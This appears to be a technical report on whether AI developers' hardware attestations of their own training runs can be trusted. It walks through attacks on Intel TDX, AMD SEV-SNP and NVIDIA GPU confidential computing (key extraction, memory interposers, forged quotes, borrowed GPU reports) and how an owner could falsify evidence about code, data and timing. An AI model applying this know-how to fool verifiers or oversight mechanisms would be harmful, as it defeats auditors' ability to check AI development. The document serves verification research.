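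A BuilderNet operator needs the network to keep sending it secrets and transactions, so the network can limit its losses by cutting off an operator it suspects. A developer attesting its own training only needs the verifier to believe the attestation, and it may already have its contract or regulatory approval by the time the verifier has doubts.

### Revoking one processor's certificate

Because these keys are specific to a processor, a vendor can revoke one certificate without affecting other customers. Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates for verifiers to check. A verifier can also keep its own list of processors it refuses.

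On AMD, a verifier can use the chip identifier in the report to exclude a single processor, provided that a VCEK signed the report. Asad and colleagues describe an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, whose certificates omit the chip identifier. AMD offers it to cloud providers that do not want customers to identify individual chips. A verifier who wants to exclude single processors should therefore accept only reports signed by a VCEK.

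Revocation works only after someone reports the theft. When a thief steals a key from a cloud company, the theft could be discovered if the company finds the interposer, the thief sells the key, or two machines in different places present the same identity on the same day. None of these is likely when a developer copies a key from its own server. The developer has no reason to report itself or share the key, and it can limit its use of the key to claims about machines it owns. The forged quotes have the same identity as the genuine server, so a verifier comparing them would find no conflict.

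If a verifier learns that an attestation key was copied but not when, it can't tell which earlier quotes are genuine. Suppose the developer submits an honest quote in February, copies the key in March and submits a forged quote in May. In September, a former employee who doesn't know when the key was copied tells the verifier that the developer has it. The verifier's records show when each quote arrived, but both quotes have valid signatures, and neither contains evidence of when the key was copied. The verifier has to discard both or risk accepting the forged one.

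The developer can also replace a revoked processor, so revocation costs it little more than a new server unless the verifier also stops trusting the developer's other machines.

### Demanding newer firmware

When an attack depends on a bug, the verifier can refuse evidence from firmware that contains it. This works only if the owner cannot run old firmware and claim that it is new. The first versions of SEV did not prevent this, because they signed every report with one fixed key per chip, and the firmware version was only a number in the report. An attacker could install old firmware, exploit it to steal the key and then sign reports for any version.

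SEV-SNP ties the key to the firmware version through a chain of hashes. Each chip has a root secret in its fuses, tiny switches that the manufacturer sets permanently. Suppose there are only four firmware versions, numbered 0 to 3, and H is a hash function that nobody can reverse in practice. The root secret is S3, and the chip computes the others in turn:

S2 = H(S3), S1 = H(S2), S0 = H(S1)

The chip gives version 1 of the firmware a key derived from S1, then blocks access to the root secret. An attacker who takes over version 1 may learn enough to imitate version 0, but cannot derive S2, the secret for version 2. A verifier that requires version 2 or later will therefore reject every report the attacker can sign. The actual chain on EPYC Milan has 256 versions, and the chip repeats the procedure for its bootloader, SEV firmware and microcode.

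An SEV-SNP report contains several version fields, and the one to check is the version the chip used to derive its signing key. This version can be older than the running firmware because AMD needs time to issue new certificates after an update. The latest report format also lists which security fixes were active when the VM started and which are active now.

Some physical attacks have firmware fixes too. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the secure processor. AMD considered the attack outside the SEV-SNP threat model but released fixes in December 2025, and a flag in the attestation report shows whether a platform has them.

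### Software attacks on SEV-SNP

If a software attack can forge a report, a developer who controls the BIOS and the hypervisor doesn't need an interposer, and a later inspection of the server would find no added device. Several such attacks on SEV-SNP appeared in 2025 and 2026.

*RMPocalypse* (2025) affects every AMD processor generation that supported SEV-SNP at the time, from Zen 3 to Zen 5. It exploits a brief gap in protection while the secure processor sets up the Reverse Map Table. A single unauthorised eight-byte write during that gap can compromise the whole table. The researchers used it to forge measurements, switch VMs to debug mode and read or change their memory, and they succeeded every time.

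Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, reach the same table by misdirecting the secure processor's writes. They then forge a measurement by replaying that of an approved VM, much as BadRAM did. The false measurement comes from a genuine secure processor whose key stays secret. In 1,006 trials, switching a VM to debug mode took two attempts on average and less than two milliseconds, and the VM could not detect the failed attempts.

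*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* places Fabricked in a wider class of attacks. The secure processor relies on the chip's internal connections to deliver its reads and writes, but the BIOS and hypervisor can configure parts of them. AMD designed these connections when the BIOS and hypervisor were trusted software, but under SEV-SNP they are untrusted. The researchers doubt that anyone can test or formally verify every possible configuration, so further attacks of this kind seem likely.

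Two more attacks followed in 2026. In *Staleus* (2026), a hostile hypervisor makes the secure processor and the main cores read different contents from the same memory. The hypervisor can then forge the records that SEV-SNP keeps about a VM, and read and write inside a VM that has passed attestation. The other attack, Mior, can fake the signed report. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reports Mior together with Skyfall, which reads data from SEV-SNP VMs, and notes that both require control of the hypervisor.

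For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum SEV-SNP firmware version that a verifier should require. The table shows these in decimal.

| Processors | Minimum version in the report | Fix released |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 29, with the flag for this fix set | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

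The bulletin's summary lists only Zen 5 products, but its fixes also cover the two older generations, so a verifier should apply the minimum to all three. The minimum versions include the fix for RMPocalypse on the newer processors. According to *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, that fix arrived with version 27 on the 8004 and 9004 series and version 4 on the 9005 series.

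A minimum version protects a verifier only against attacks the verifier knows about. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025. The first fix came out almost four months later, and AMD did not publish its bulletin until 14 April 2026. A verifier that demanded the newest firmware in October 2025 would have accepted a vulnerable machine. Schlüter and colleagues point out that disclosure is awkward in confidential computing because the cloud providers who have to install the fixes may also be the attackers. A developer that owns its servers is in the same position. It receives the new firmware, and can compare it with the old version, months before the verifier learns of a reason to require the update.

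### Refusing a product line

On EPYC Milan (the 7003 series), the first processor line with SEV-SNP, demanding newer firmware does not help against an owner who has stolen the root secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes extracting the secret using software alone, first by running custom code on the secure processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, and then by exploiting missing write protection on the fuses.

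In the four-version example, the attack yields S3, from which anyone can compute S2, S1 and S0. The owner of a Milan server can therefore sign a report with any firmware version in it, including version 29, which AMD recommends after Fabricked. A verifier can't rely on the flag for the fix either, because the forger writes the whole report.

The researchers reported the theft of the root secret to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on the flaw AMD had already disclosed. Asad and colleagues note that AMD had patched the flaw. But the patch did not remove it from existing chips, because it is in start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture, and that code still accepts old firmware. The patch protected SEV-SNP users by letting verifiers reject the old versions. An owner who rolls back to old firmware and extracts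 the root secret can then sign attestation reports as if the chip were running a new version, which defeats the protection that AMD's answer relies on.

A developer with its own machines already had a way to do this. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* cites work from 2021 in which Buhren and colleagues disturbed the secure processor's voltage supply to extract such secrets from AMD processors up to Zen 3. That attack required opening the server, which makes it much harder for a remote attacker but hardly hinders the owner.

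Each Milan chip has a different root secret, so extracting one lets an attacker forge reports only for that chip. But an owner can extract the secret from every chip it owns, and if it doesn't disclose this, the verifier has no reason to revoke any of them. The safe course is to refuse all Milan processors, which a verifier can do by rejecting AMD's intermediate certificate for that family. This should have little effect on large training runs, since Milan uses DDR4 memory and recent AI servers use DDR5.

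Refusing a product line is much harder after TEE.fail, because a verifier that refused every affected line would have almost nothing left to accept. Newer firmware does not stop the attack, and if an update gave the server a new provisioning certification key, the owner could extract it the same way. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some blockchain projects are now moving to lists of individual processors known to be in secure places.

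## Why GPU attestation depends on the processor's

The attacks described so far target the central processor and its memory, but a large training run does nearly all its arithmetic on GPUs. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode and sign their own attestation reports. A verifier can trust these reports even if the owner has copied the server's Intel key, but they cover only the GPU's identity, firmware and settings. The verifier still depends on the confidential VM to report which code and data the GPU received.

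NVIDIA introduced its GPUs' confidential computing mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. Much of the design is undocumented. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it by tracing how an H100 communicates with its driver, the software that controls the GPU. The paper explains that the mode cannot work alone, because the driver has to run in a confidential VM protected by TDX or SEV.

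### How a GPU proves its identity and firmware

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, then certifies that key with the device identity key. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key, much as AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version.

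Software inside the confidential VM can then check the GPU. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the driver's copy of NVIDIA's root certificate with its own, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It checks the signatures, uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked, and then requests the attestation report.

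The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the software uses to look up reference values that NVIDIA has signed. If all the records match these values, the VM's user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a system for confidential AI, someone relying on a Hopper attestation report can verify that NVIDIA made the GPU and that it is running in confidential mode. The reference values describe NVIDIA's firmware and driver, so matching them gives no information about a developer's training program or data.

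### How the VM and GPU set up an encrypted channel

The driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden even if someone records every message. The exchange is part of a standard protocol called SPDM. On an H100, the driver and firmware derive 44 keys from the secret, each for a particular kind of traffic.

The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the VM and the GPU can access. The GPU copies the data from there, checks it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The GPU returns results the same way.

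This channel has the freshness that server memory encryption lacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each message has a check value and that both ends count messages. The receiver uses its own count to decrypt, so an old message fails the check. If an interposer discarded a write to the bounce buffer, the GPU should reject the old data left there. But this protection begins only when the driver encrypts the data. Before that, a training batch sits in the VM's private memory, where the processor would accept an old version.

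Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the channel. The host can read and change some of the unencrypted pointers that organise the driver's commands to the GPU. It could use them to reorder, repeat or skip commands, but could not change a command's encrypted contents. Gu and colleagues could not determine how well the mode protects the traffic of CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, because key parts of that software are closed source. This traffic includes the training data and the programs that process it. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

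### What a remote verifier receives

A remote verifier needs evidence from both the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement on an Intel server, where the verifier receives a TDX quote for the VM and NVIDIA's report for the GPU.

Intel's Trust Authority service offers a combined check of a confidential VM and its H100 or B200 GPUs (Intel, 2026). Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and NVIDIA, explain that the service returns one signed token containing separate tokens for the processor and the GPU. Intel's signature on the combined token shows that its service issued the two results together, but not that the two chips are in the same server.

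The evidence for that connection comes from software in the VM. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* tells customers to verify that they have NVIDIA's official driver, because the driver sets up the session with the GPU and is the root of trust for GPU attestation. If the VM's measurement is true and nobody has tampered with the VM since launch, the verifier can reasonably trust that approved software checked a GPU and opened an encrypted channel to it.

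If the measurement is false, the verifier doesn't know which software did the checking. Gu and colleagues write that any compromise of the confidential VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

### A report from another computer's GPU

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues did this by combining their forged TDX quotes with an NVIDIA attestation from another computer, which they presented as their own machine's.

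Suppose a verifier sends a random number and asks for both pieces of evidence. The forger writes the number into a false quote and passes the same number to a computer with a genuine GPU in confidential mode. The verifier would see the following results.

| Check | Source of the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The quote's certificates lead to Intel | Copied processor key | Pass |
| The quote contains the approved measurement | The forger | Pass |
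| The quote contains the random number | The forger | Pass |
| The GPU's certificates lead to NVIDIA | Genuine GPU elsewhere | Pass |
| The GPU's firmware matches the reference values | Genuine GPU elsewhere | Pass |
| The GPU's report contains the random number | Genuine GPU elsewhere | Pass |

The GPU that signs the attestation report need not run any of the workload. The owner can run it on another GPU with confidential mode off, and can read and change everything there.

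Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on two applications built with dstack. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, documents in which people write and run code, and the other is a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. A notebook user would have had good reason to think the operator could not see their code and data.

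SecurityWeek summarised this as a way to compromise NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, which fairly describes what users lost, although TEE.fail did not break the GPU itself. The GPU's report was true, and the false quote misled the verifier about which machine the GPU was in. The researchers did not forge an NVIDIA signature or alter the GPU's firmware. They also did not extract an NVIDIA key, so NVIDIA's revocation service offers no remedy.

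Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal in an NVIDIA white paper. They said this included ensuring that interposers on DDR memory cannot leak data or code. They excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" and left protecting the VM's memory to the processor vendors. Intel (2025) and AMD exclude interposer attacks, so NVIDIA's goal depends on a defence that neither promises.

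### Why a recent report can come from the wrong machine

The verifier's random number is also called a nonce, but unlike the nonce in an ECDSA signature, it is not secret. In Google Cloud's instructions, whoever requests the GPU evidence first generates a 32-byte nonce. Its presence in the GPU's report shows that the report is recent, as it does in a processor's report.

A verifier needs a binding, which is evidence that this GPU serves this VM on this processor. A nonce shows only that the processor's quote and the GPU's report are recent. If the verifier sends the number 7319, a processor in one building can return it in a quote and a GPU in another building can return it in a report, but neither document would identify the other machine.

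A binding created by having the GPU sign the VM's public key along with the nonce would not stop a forger. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the VM checks the GPU, but nothing requires the GPU to check that the driver is running in a genuine confidential VM. The forger could therefore send its own public key to the distant GPU and get back a signed report containing it. Making the GPU check the VM's quote first would not help either, because the forger can sign a false quote for the GPU as easily as for the verifier.

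### Trusted device assignment in 2026

Processor and GPU makers are working on a stronger connection, known as trusted device assignment or Trusted I/O. It uses the TDISP standard, which governs how a device such as a GPU joins a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

When the host assigns a GPU to a VM, trusted firmware on the processor's side authenticates the GPU, checks its measurements and passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. The hardware then encrypts the link between the chips, and the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly, without a bounce buffer. On Intel servers, the TDX module controls which private memory the GPU can reach. On AMD servers, a Secure Device Table records the security status of each device. In both designs, the processor enforces the assignment, so it no longer depends on the driver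 alone.

Software support for trusted device assignment was incomplete in early 2026. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 showed that Hopper and Blackwell still sent data only through bounce buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for link encryption and device authentication, and developers planned to add the rest in later versions. NVIDIA's white paper had already described TDISP as an option for Blackwell, but only with a compatible processor, firmware and driver. A verifier therefore cannot tell from the GPU's model name whether a server uses trusted device assignment.

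NVIDIA pairs its next generation of GPUs, Rubin, with its own Vera processor in Vera Rubin systems. In May 2026, Red Hat (2026) listed confidential computing as available on Hopper and Blackwell, and said Rubin would follow "in the future". On a Vera Rubin system, the VM's evidence would come from Vera. A verifier would therefore have to assess how Vera protects its memory and signing keys, instead of relying on what is known about Intel's and AMD's chips.

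The *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a July draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines a format for a token that covers both a TDX VM and its GPUs. The profile assumes that the set of components stays fixed after the check, and it requires the system to block any attempt to add a GPU later. The token describes the machine only at the time the evidence was produced, so a verifier of a month-long run also needs to know that the approved software would have refused any GPU added during the run.

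Trusted device assignment would repair some claims but not others.

| Claim | What a binding adds | What the claim still rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine and has approved firmware | Nothing, since the GPU's report already shows this | The GPU's key |
| The GPU serves the VM described in the quote | Evidence from the processor's trusted firmware | The processor's key and an untampered TEE |
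| The GPU received the approved code and data | Nothing directly | The processor's key, a true measurement and an untampered VM |

If the processor's quote is not forged, a binding between the processor and its GPUs would reveal when a GPU report came from another server. The binding would also make the VM less dependent on its driver. However, an owner with a copy of the processor's key could still forge the processor's statement about which GPUs it serves, just as the owner can forge the measurement.

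### What the GPUs can show about training

During training, the VM sends the GPUs small programs and batches of data, and the GPUs return results. Suppose a developer trains on datasets A, B and C, but wants the verifier to believe it used only A and B. The GPUs perform the same kinds of matrix multiplication on all three datasets, and their reports contain the same firmware measurements whether or not C is included. The program in the VM records which datasets the run used.

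A developer that owns its machines may not need to borrow a GPU report. With DDRop, it can run an altered training program in a real TDX VM, connected to its own GPUs in confidential mode, and falsify only the VM's measurement. The GPU reports would then come from the GPUs that did the training, and a binding to the VM would be accurate, but the verifier would still be wrong about which program controlled the GPUs.

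GPU evidence still has some value when the processor's evidence is false. NVIDIA supports up to eight GPUs per confidential VM, so a run on 500 eight-GPU servers could produce 4,000 GPU reports, each with a different device certificate. If all the reports contain the verifier's nonce, the developer had access to 4,000 genuine GPUs in confidential mode at about the time the verifier issued it. That may help the verifier check how much hardware the developer claims to have, but the GPUs could have spent the rest of the month on another job.

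Hopper systems also leave a physical route of attack that bypasses the processor. When a VM uses eight Hopper GPUs, the traffic between them over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, is unencrypted. Gu and colleagues warn that someone who can intercept this traffic may be able to read or alter it. In training, GPUs combine their updates to the model over these links, so an owner who could alter the traffic might change the resulting checkpoint while the approved program ran normally in the VM. Blackwell encrypts NVLink in its confidential mode, so a verifier has reason to prefer it for self-attested runs even without trusted device assignment.

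## What a developer's own attestation of a training run can prove

A quote and a GPU report identify machines and the software loaded on them. For a verifier to learn anything about a model, the software in the confidential VM must also record which data it read and which weights it produced, and put that record in the quote. Published schemes do this with little overhead, but they assume that nobody tampers with the server's memory, and a developer that owns its servers can tamper with it.

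### From Laminator to PAL\*M

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) proposed the first general scheme of this kind in *LAMINATOR*. They started from model cards, short documents in which AI companies describe how they trained a model and how well it performs. Readers have to trust the company that wrote the card. Laminator instead trains the model inside an SGX enclave, where a Python program hashes the data while loading it. When training ends, the enclave obtains a quote that ties the hash of the trained model to the hashes of its architecture and training dataset. The verifier checks the quote and uses the enclave's measurement to look up what that enclave may attest to.

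Hashing and signing take very little time. Duddu and colleagues trained six small models on a server processor without a GPU. For the smallest, with about 12,000 parameters, the proof of training added 35 milliseconds (0.32%) to an 11-second job. The longest job took 59 hours, and its proof added about an eighth of a second. Zero-knowledge proofs, which replace trusted hardware with mathematics, are far slower. Duddu and colleagues cite one that needs 72 seconds for a single pass over the data with logistic regression, one of the simplest models.

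Laminator does not use GPUs, and the largest model in its tests had under 15 million parameters. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of Laminator's four authors, extended the approach to language models, using a TDX confidential VM and an NVIDIA H100. A request to PAL\*M names an operation, such as training, and includes a challenge, a value that the quote must repeat. The VM carries out the operation and puts the operation's name, the challenge and hashes of the inputs and outputs in the quote. For training, the inputs are the dataset, the architecture, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. The output is the trained model. The evidence also includes NVIDIA's attestation of the GPU.

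Large datasets require a different way of hashing. They stay on disk, where the host's software could change a record after the VM has hashed it but before the VM uses it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the training program reads it. But training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would differ every time. PAL\*M turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers:

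H = h(r1, 1) × h(r2, 2) × … × h(rn, n) mod q

Here r1 is the first record in the dataset, h is a hash function that also takes the record's position as input, and q is a large prime number. Suppose three records hash to 5, 7 and 11, and q is 101. The product of the hashes is 385, or 82 modulo 101, whatever order the program reads the records in. If an intruder replaces the last record with one that hashes to 13, the product becomes 455, or 51 modulo 101, and the verifier sees the mismatch.

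Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the overhead by training GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, for almost seven hours. The proof took up 0.014% of the total time when the dataset fitted in memory and 5.61% when it stayed on disk. Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds, and training on it takes about 43. Hashing adds proportionally more time to lighter work, such as preparing a dataset kept on disk, which took about 60% longer with PAL\*M than without it. The baseline is the same job in an ordinary TDX VM, so all these figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

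### What the schemes assume about the owner

Both papers assume the developer may lie. Duddu and colleagues trust only the TEE on the prover's platform, not the operating system or hypervisor. They acknowledge that a leaked attestation key would undermine the scheme, but call this problem orthogonal to their work and leave it to the platform's maker.

One requirement of PAL\*M is that a malicious prover cannot generate false attestations, but its threat model excludes physical attacks, including memory-bus interposers, for which it cites TEE.fail. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches every possible sequence of messages for one that breaks a security goal. It found none, but the Tamarin model assumes that the signing key never leaves Intel's Quoting Enclave. An owner who copies a server's provisioning certification key, as in TEE.fail, can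 certify its own signing key, so the proof no longer applies.

The schemes are therefore well suited to cases where a dishonest developer rents servers from an honest cloud company. When the developer owns the servers, the attacks the schemes don't cover matter most to the verifier.

Neither scheme has yet produced a proof for training across many servers. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each server could prove what it did with its share of the dataset, since multiplying the servers' hashes gives the hash of the whole dataset. They leave the rest of the design, including how to deal with a corrupted server, to future work.

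### Five claims about a run on 1,000 servers

Suppose someone completes that design, and a developer uses it to train a model in March and April on 1,000 of its own TDX servers, each with eight GPUs. The approved program runs in a confidential VM on every server and hashes that server's share of the data. One lead server combines the hashes, adds the hash of the final checkpoint and sends the verifier a quote for the whole run. The other servers also send quotes, which the verifier uses only to count processors. Periodically during the run, the verifier sends a random number, which the lead server must return in a new quote with the hash of the current weights.

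The table shows whether each of the developer's five claims holds when an intruder controls an honest owner's host software, when the owner can falsify measurements on its own machines, and when the owner has one stolen attestation key.

| Claim | Evidence | Honest owner, compromised host software | Owner falsifies measurements | Owner has one stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approved code trained the model | Measurement in the quote | Holds | Fails | Fails |
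| The run used the dataset with this hash | Hash computed by the program | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The run produced the checkpoint with this hash | Hash computed by the program | Holds | Identifies the file, not its origin | Identifies the file, not its origin |
| The run used these 1,000 servers | Processor certificates and GPU reports | Holds | Servers exist, their work is unproven | Servers exist, their work is unproven |
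| Training took place in March and April | The verifier's random numbers | Holds | Dates the quotes, not the training | Dates the quotes, not the training |

#### An intruder in the host software

All five claims hold against an intruder who controls the operating system and hypervisor but not the confidential VMs. If the intruder loads a different program, the measurement changes. If they alter the dataset on disk, its hash changes. If they swap the checkpoint after training, the file no longer matches the signed hash. They also cannot forge a processor certificate or respond to the verifier's random number before the verifier sends it.

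This result holds only if the firmware has no flaws like those behind the software attacks on SEV-SNP and the intruder stays outside the VM. A bug in the training software could let the intruder in after launch without changing the measurement. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that such bugs are common in widely used machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch, and that an intruder could replace a model's weights after the VM has measured them.

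Their remedy, EVOLVE, modifies a program so that a monitor checks its writes to memory and the jumps whose destinations are not fixed in advance. The quote then shows whether anything other than the requested operation could have affected the output. EVOLVE's prototype works on models that answer requests, not on training, and it increased the average time per request by 7% for a decision tree and 113% for a small neural network. EVOLVE also does not cover physical attacks, so it improves only this column of the table.

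#### Code and dataset

An owner with DDRop or a stolen key can show the verifier the approved measurement no matter which program did the training. The dataset claim fails too, because the program computes the dataset hash. An altered program can train on datasets A, B and C and report the hash of only A and B. With a stolen key, the owner can put that hash in the forged quote.

Even a true dataset hash only identifies a set of bytes. It does not reveal whether a file named "licensed news" contains pirated books. Duddu and colleagues therefore combine attestations with certificates from outside organisations that vouch for a dataset's origin or quality. Approved code needs outside review too. Attestation can show that a training program ran, but not that it correctly implements differential privacy, a method that limits what a model can reveal about individual records. Trusted Computing Group's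 *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) likewise says that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit.

#### Checkpoint

A verifier who has a copy of the checkpoint can hash the file and compare the result with the hash in the quote. This comparison does not rely on the processor, so the hash still identifies the file even if the owner has tampered with the evidence. But the owner could have produced that file with any code and data.

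A verifier who can only send requests to the finished model cannot make the comparison, and may not know whether the responses come from the attested checkpoint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a related problem, "portfolio blindness". AI companies keep many checkpoints, customised versions and internal models, so an auditor can reach a correct conclusion about one of them and still get the wrong impression of the company.

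#### Hardware

Falsifying a measurement does not change which processor signs the quote, so 1,000 different certificates still show that the developer had access to 1,000 genuine processors. One stolen key could add at most one server to that count. But like GPU reports, the certificates do not show that these machines trained this model.

A developer's attestations also cannot show that it used no other machines. This matters for laws that set a threshold for the computation used in training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes signed measurements of computation to help enforce such thresholds. To apply a threshold, the verifier needs to know the most computation the developer could have used, but a list of declared servers gives only a minimum. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search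 for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking declared uses, and a developer's own attestation helps only with the latter.

#### Time

The owner can't know the verifier's random number before the verifier sends it, so a quote containing that number must have been signed afterward, even if the owner has a stolen key.

In an honest run, the quotes also show when the training happened, because the approved program includes a hash of the current weights with each random number. An owner who can falsify the evidence could save checkpoints during training, finish in February, and then report the hash of a saved checkpoint whenever a random number arrives. The quotes would be dated correctly, but the training would seem to have happened later than it did.

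This works only if the verifier chooses the challenge. PAL\*M lets verifiers check a quote without having taken part in the run, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend using a timestamp as the challenge for most operations. A developer that requests its own attestation could enter any date.

### How the cost grows with the number of servers

In the example so far, the verifier relies on the lead server's quote for everything except the number of machines, so an owner who can falsify measurements only has to tamper with that server. The verifier can make this harder by requiring every server to attest its own part of the work.

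To run an altered program on all 1,000 servers, the developer has to falsify 1,000 measurements. DDRop requires a separate interposer on each server for as long as the server's VM runs. At $159 each, the parts would cost $159,000, which a company with 8,000 AI GPUs can afford, but someone also has to install the interposers and keep the servers running with them.

The timing of the requests matters too. If the verifier asked for quotes only after the run and allowed a week for responses, the developer could train with no protection and then move ten interposers from server to server. Covering all 1,000 servers would take 100 rounds, or about four days at an hour per round, including restarts. The verifier can prevent this by sending requests to all the servers at unpredictable moments during the run and requiring responses within a few minutes.

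An owner who has stolen a signing key from one server, however, can train on all 1,000 servers without any TEE and sign the false statements on a laptop. Signing a thousand statements takes little longer than signing one, so doubling the size of the cluster adds almost no work to the forgery.

But a copied key identifies only one server, so a verifier who compares the certificates will notice the repetition.

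| What the verifier requires | Owner who falsifies measurements | Owner with one stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| One quote for the whole run | Tampers with one server | Can forge the quote |
| 1,000 quotes, each from a different processor | Tampers with 1,000 servers | Can forge only one of them |

To forge the complete set of attestations, the owner would have to copy 1,000 keys. The labour would grow with the number of servers, but one interposer would be enough, because the owner could use it on each server in turn before the run began. An inspector who opened the servers during training would find no interposer.

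One server with false evidence can make the claim about the dataset false, even if the other 999 provide genuine evidence. In a common training method, each server calculates a change to the weights from its share of the data, and the cluster applies the average. If three servers calculate changes of 2, 4 and 6 to one weight, the average is 4. If the third server reports 60 instead, the average becomes 22. A developer could use the server with false evidence to let an undisclosed dataset influence the weights, while the others correctly attest the data they read. The approved program could limit how far any server moves the average, but smaller changes could still add up over thousands of steps.

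### Publishing a hash before the run

A developer can also publish the hashes of its code and dataset before training starts, for example in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but nobody can secretly edit. The hashes' usefulness as evidence depends on the practical impossibility of finding two datasets with the same hash. It does not depend on any processor or signing key, so the attacks on memory do not affect it.

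Suppose the developer publishes the hash of datasets A and B in February.

| What the developer does | Does the February hash expose it? |
|---|---|
| In June, says that it trained on A and D | Yes, because A and D have a different hash |
| In June, gives an inspector a cleaned-up copy of B | Yes, because any change to B changes the hash |
| In March, trains on A, B and C, but always says that it used A and B | No, because its story never changes |

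The log records what the developer said, whether or not it was true, but a false statement in February limits what the developer can claim later. If the finished model recites long passages that appear only in C, the developer cannot claim that C was part of the declared dataset. Without the earlier hash, the developer could have added C to the declared dataset later and produced a licence for it.

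A developer could get around this by publishing hashes of several datasets and later pointing to whichever is most convenient. The verifier should therefore accept only one entry per run, and that entry should identify the run. Trusted Computing Group adds that a log stops an operator from hiding that it deployed a malicious program, but does not guarantee that anyone inspected the program.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a training run step by step. For every update to the model, the system stores a fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the data used. It also repeats a random sample of the updates to check that the declared code and data lead from one fingerprint to the next. If the system repeats each update with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of missing all of k false updates is (1 − p)^k. With p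 at 1% and 300 false updates, that is about 5%. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19%.

This could catch a developer whose dataset list was false from the start, without a TEE. But the practical version relies on an obfuscated program that runs beside the trainer's software and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program and has only user-level control of the machine. A developer that administers its own servers has more control than that, and a key hidden in software may be no harder to steal than one in a processor.

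### Is self-attestation worthless?

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reported that after TEE.fail, a three-minute attack, Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's protections "can no longer be trusted". When developers attest to their own training runs, a dishonest developer can produce a quote that looks just as good as an honest one's, and the honest developer would have told the truth without it. If both can pass the same checks, the quote does not help the verifier tell them apart.

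The value of a quote depends on who is likely to be behind a false claim. Attestation can expose false claims caused by mistakes or intruders, but not those from an owner who is willing and able to forge the evidence. As an invented example, suppose 100 developers make claims about their training and 20 of the claims are false, 12 because of mistakes or intruders and 8 because the owners forged quotes. If attestation exposes all 12, then 88 claims pass and 80 of them are true, which raises the share of true claims from 80% to 91%. If forgers made all 20 false claims, every claim would pass and the share would stay at 80%.

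Intruders are a realistic concern, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists sabotage of highly capable AI systems among the security risks auditors should examine. An outsider who breaks into a developer's network might add poisoned records to a dataset or replace a checkpoint. With a scheme like PAL\*M, the intruder would also have to break into the confidential VM or the hardware to hide the change. This requirement protects the developer as much as the verifier.

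Attestation also catches honest mistakes. An engineer may train on last month's copy of a dataset, which still contains records the company has since removed, while the model card describes the new copy. A hash of the data computed during training would not match the hash of the new copy, so the developer or the verifier could find the error.

These checks also make it harder to pass off a lie as an accident. A developer can blame a careless employee for a wrong entry in a model card, but it would struggle to blame one for an interposer in a server or a valid quote describing a program that never ran. Discovering either would show that someone had set out to deceive the verifier.

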